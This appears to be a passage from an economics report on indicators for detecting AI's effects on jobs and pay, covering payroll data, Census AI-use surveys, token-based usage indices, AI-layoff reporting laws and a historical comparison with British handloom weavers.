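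A falling rate doesn't always mean a falling income. Suppose a translator charges 12 cents a word and translates 400 words an hour, earning $48. Clients then start paying her 5 cents a word to correct machine translations, and she gets through 1,100 words an hour. Her rate has fallen 58 percent, but she now earns $55 an hour. But if her paid hours also drop from 30 to 20 a week, her weekly income falls from $1,440 to $1,100. A useful series would need to include the rate, the speed and the paid hours.

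Household figures arrive too late to give early warning, but they belong on the list because only they show whether a family's total income and spending fell.

### What payroll records leave out

ADP's records are probably the fastest source of data on young people's employment by occupation. About a quarter of 22- to 25-year-olds age out of the group each year, so a hiring freeze shows up quickly even if nobody is laid off.

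The dashboard follows 25,000 firms, which had 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that early-career workers were 7.4 percent of them and that the least exposed fifth of occupations had only 6.4 percent of employment. If early-career workers were spread evenly across occupations, only about 22,000 of them would be in the least exposed fifth. Combining the three less exposed groups, as the 19 percent figure does, is therefore safer than comparing the most and least exposed fifths.

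The sample also includes only firms that stayed with ADP for all five years. It would leave out a start-up that uses AI agents to do with three people what used to take thirty, as well as any competitor the start-up drove out of business. The records could therefore miss jobs lost when new firms replace old ones.

Job titles are missing for roughly 30 percent of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample. They filled many of the gaps with titles from the same worker's earlier or later records. This may work least well for new hires, who have no earlier record at that firm, though the main results barely changed when the researchers excluded the filled-in titles.

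Comparing headline figures from different versions of the study can also mislead. The version with data to July 2025 emphasized a regression estimate of 13 percent. The simpler comparison now in use gives 15 percent for the same data and 19 percent for June 2026, so the gap widened by 4 points in eleven months, not the 6 points suggested by comparing the headlines.

Government records are a slower check. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Lee Tucker that finds similar raw patterns by age and industry, but the Stanford lab notes that some of those trends may have begun before ChatGPT's release.

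### What counts as using AI

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers AI use by industry. Its sample of 1.2 million businesses is surveyed in rotation, 200,000 every two weeks, so each business answers about every twelve weeks (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Census Bureau, 2026) reports that 39.7 percent of businesses in the information sector and about 14 percent in retail used AI in the period ending in early May 2026.

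Estimates of AI use vary widely with the people surveyed and the measure used. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Jeffrey Allen's San Francisco Fed note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), cites a survey in which 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, although the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The employment-weighted figure is the most useful of these for judging the risk to workers.

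Changes in wording have made the Census series hard to compare over time. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 12 percent of firms with at least 250 employees said yes that September. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the figure was around 30 percent by February and 40.7 percent by October 2026. Only the rise from 30 to 40.7 percent compares answers to the same question. Since October 19, because of an executive order, the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". A shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements may not call that super intelligence, so a dip in the next few readings would be weak evidence that AI use had fallen.

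The bureau has also asked directly about jobs. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that in the latest round, 2.3 percent of firms said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months and 2.0 percent said AI had reduced it. Nearly all the other firms reported no change. This is some evidence against widespread layoffs, but it counts firms rather than jobs, and a manager who leaves a junior post empty may well answer "no change". Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment over the past three years, but on average they expected AI to cut it by 0.7 percent over the next three. Those expectations are worth tracking too, because they might fall sharply before hiring changes.

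AI developers can see what people use their models for. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts requests to Claude models by task, and separates requests that hand over a whole task from those in which a person works with the model. Young people's employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people hand over whole tasks, so this distinction is more informative than total use. But the index covers only one company's customers. The March 2025 release included only the consumer app, while later releases added businesses that build the model into their own software. If those businesses hand over whole tasks more often, the measured share of such requests would rise between releases even if no one had changed how they worked.

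Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an "AI intensity index" that would cover many companies at once. AI providers already meter how many tokens, or pieces of words, their models process. Under the proposal, they would convert this usage into a common unit and report it by the customer's industry and region, without identifying individual firms. The index could show within days that law firms had doubled their use of AI, a change that a yes-or-no survey could not detect.

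Tokens are a poor measure of work done, however. Korinek and McKelvey found that answers became 2.2 times as long each year, so the index would rise 120 percent a year even if people asked the same questions. Providers also can't meter open-weight models that firms run on their own computers. And the index would record use where the customer is, which may not be where the jobs disappear. If a magazine stops hiring illustrators and buys AI images from an agency, the index would record the increase in the agency's industry. Counting completed tasks or spending instead would fix the problem of longer answers, but not the other two.

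Even a good index wouldn't show when jobs are about to be lost. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) note that extending AI from isolated tasks to whole workflows requires costly work to fit it into a firm's own systems, and that nobody can observe this cost directly. AI use could therefore rise for years with little effect on jobs, then affect them quickly once the systems were ready.

### Satellite and distributional accounts

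A satellite account regroups figures from the national accounts to show an activity that is spread across several standard industries. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) gives tourism and the marine economy as examples. In June the BEA (2026) announced that experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy would come out this year.

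A satellite account for AI would measure the production of AI, including data centers and algorithms, but not the losses of the people it replaces. It would still help to interpret the labor share. Suppose that AI producers pay 20 percent of their income to workers and the rest of the economy pays 60 percent. If AI production grows from 0.8 to 3 percent of the economy, the national labor share falls by about 0.9 points, even though neither group pays workers a smaller share of its income. A satellite account that included wages could separate this shift from a fall in the labor share within law firms or banks.

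Distributional accounts divide national totals among households. The BEA now regularly publishes the distribution of personal income, which includes government benefits and so shows whether benefits made up for lost wages. But personal income leaves out the profits that companies keep, so it understates owners' gains. Academic distributional accounts, such as the Realtime Inequality project of Thomas Blanchet, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, assign those profits to shareholders and provide quarterly estimates. Their most recent figures rely on older tax records for much of the detail, and economists dispute how to allocate income that never appears on a tax return. The direction of change in these estimates is therefore more useful for early warning than their level.

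### Laws that make employers report AI layoffs

Since 2025, New York has asked employers whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no employer's notice cited AI in the first year. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts nationwide that employers attributed to AI between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Employers have reasons to hide AI's role from a labor department and to exaggerate it to investors, so I wouldn't trust either number as a count of jobs lost to AI.

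California's new law, SB 951, will require more detail from July 2027. An employer whose mass layoff results "in whole or in substantial part" from AI or other automation must list the job functions it will automate, and the state must publish quarterly summaries. The law keeps the existing size thresholds and penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, so small layoffs will still go unreported. Connecticut's law, in force since October, also requires layoff notices to address AI.

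These laws cover layoffs, but the clearest American evidence so far concerns hiring. Earlier versions of SB 951 would also have required employers to notify the state after permanently ending hiring or contracting for a position because of AI, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. This requirement would have covered some freelance work. Lawmakers removed it before the bill passed, according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026).

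A bill in the U.S. Congress would partly fill the gap. The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require quarterly reports of layoffs, unfilled positions, hiring and retraining due to AI, according to MeriTalk. The Senate sent it to committee in November 2025, and House members introduced their own version in June. If it passes, employers will still have to judge why they didn't fill a job, which is harder than saying why they cut one. The reports' lists of automated job functions may be more useful than their totals, because they would show which trades' contract rates to follow.

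### Would these indicators have worked in Britain?

If a British statistical office had published equivalents of these seven indicators from 1800 to 1840, the first alarm would have been false. A poor harvest made food very scarce in 1800, so real median pay would have dropped sharply. Using the output deflator would probably not have prevented the false alarm, since grain was a large part of what Britain produced.

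Piece rates in handloom weaving would have given the first accurate warning. Weavers' pay peaked around 1805, and within three years they were petitioning Parliament for a minimum wage. An index of machine use in weaving would have moved years later. Edward Baines, a historian of the cotton industry writing in the 1830s, put the number of power looms in Britain at only about 2,400 in 1813, compared with 100,000 twenty years later. Rates must therefore have started to fall mainly because so many people had taken up weaving and war had disrupted trade. Falling rates would have correctly shown that weavers were in trouble, but anyone who blamed machines for the initial fall would have been mostly wrong.

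Youth hiring would have been falsely reassuring during the Industrial Revolution. The number of weavers kept growing until about 1820, so many young people were still entering a trade whose pay had been falling for well over a decade. Children also started work younger after the Napoleonic Wars, often because their families were poor, but a statistical office might have mistaken this for strong demand for labor. This is a good reason to track starting pay along with hiring.

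A correctly measured labor share would have given no warning, since on Crafts's figures it rose slightly over these years. If the office had used the cost of living instead of an output deflator, it would have raised another false alarm by reporting a fall. Household budgets would have shown how badly outworkers' families were doing by the 1830s, a generation after their pay had peaked.

This test overstates how useful piece rates would have been as an early warning, because anyone choosing trades today knows what happened to the weavers. A statistician in 1800 might not have tracked a trade whose pay was rising. With AI, it would be safer to track a wide range of contract trades, including those that are doing well.

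### Reading the indicators together

All the rules in this table are the author's own inferences, and nobody has tested them on past data.

| Pattern | Likeliest reading | Check next |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share down, real median pay up | Owners are gaining faster than workers, but typical workers are not poorer | Pay and spending in the lower half |
| Labor share steady, young people's hiring down only in exposed occupations | Beginners are losing out, but they are too few to move the share | Starting pay, and whether other jobs absorb them |
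| Median pay up, fewer low-paid jobs | The rise is at least partly a composition effect | Pay of continuing workers, and total pay |
| Contract rates down, employees' pay steady | Clients may be replacing freelancers first | Freelancers' speed and paid hours |
| Median pay up with the output deflator, flat with the consumer deflator | Consumer prices are absorbing the gain | Prices by income group |
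| Labor share steady, average pay up, median flat | The gains are going to top earners | Bonuses and vested shares |
| AI use up, everything else steady | Firms are using AI without cutting pay or jobs so far | Executives' hiring plans |

Recent US data come closest to the first pattern. Over the past year the labor share fell while average real hourly pay rose slightly. Young people's employment in exposed occupations has also kept falling behind. This suggests a real problem for some beginners and little gain from growth for other workers, but not a general fall in living standards.

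Past annual updates have revised the labor share by about a point, so another inferred rule is to ignore any smaller change over a year until the annual update confirms it.

### Business cycles, tariffs and taxes

To separate AI from a recession, one can compare young and older workers in exposed occupations, and then subtract the same comparison for other occupations:

AI signal = (young − older, exposed jobs) − (young − older, other jobs)

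Suppose a recession cuts employment in exposed jobs by 8 percent for young workers and 4 percent for older ones, and in other jobs by 7 and 3 percent. The gap between young and older workers is −4 points in both kinds of jobs, so the signal is zero. If young workers' employment in exposed jobs instead falls 11 percent while the other three groups grow 5 percent, the gap is −16 points in exposed jobs and zero in other jobs, so the signal is −16. Economists often use this kind of comparison, but treating the result as a sign of AI's effects is the author's inference. The signal would understate the damage if AI also hurt older workers, and it would give a false alarm if a slump hit beginners in software harder than beginners elsewhere.

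The labor share is a second clue because it usually rose in recessions before 2000. Weak hiring therefore suggests a recession more strongly when the share is rising than when it is falling. This is also an inference, and it is less reliable than it used to be because the share has behaved less regularly since 2000.

Brookings suggests that if an industry's productivity jumps while its AI use is climbing, technology is the likely cause. This rule seems to give AI too much credit, because Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI in the first place. Productivity and AI use could therefore rise together without AI causing the gain.

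Tariff refunds could distort comparisons of pay and profits in 2026. After the Supreme Court ruled some tariffs unlawful in February, the government owed businesses about $166 billion in refunds. The BEA recorded the whole amount in the first quarter as a capital transfer, which counts in neither profits nor GDP. If it had counted as profit, employees' share of gross domestic income would have fallen by about a percentage point for one quarter. Companies may include the refunds in the earnings they report to shareholders, so comparing pay with those earnings could show a fall in labor's share that never happened.

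The refunds could even raise labor's measured share. Axios' *The U.S. economy's tariff refund cushion* (2026) reports that many companies planned to use the money to absorb higher costs and that some would cut prices. Lower prices reduce measured profits, but the refunds that paid for them don't count as income.

A change in corporate tax can move the labor share if owners respond by relabeling their pay or changing their firm's legal form. This report's rule is to look for a sudden shift from pay to profit around the date of the tax change, concentrated in small owner-managed firms, with no change in employment or hours. AI would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Faster tax write-offs for equipment matter less, because the national accounts use their own estimates of how quickly equipment wears out.

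A more direct test is whether labor's share falls most in the industries that use AI most. Highfill and Samuels found that it did in 2022 and 2023. But a companion paper, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, found that AI use was associated with a shift toward younger and less educated workers, which is hard to reconcile with the payroll evidence on beginners. Newer data would help settle this, but the industry accounts the BEA published in April 2026 stop at 2024. On that schedule, the 2026 figures will arrive in April 2028.
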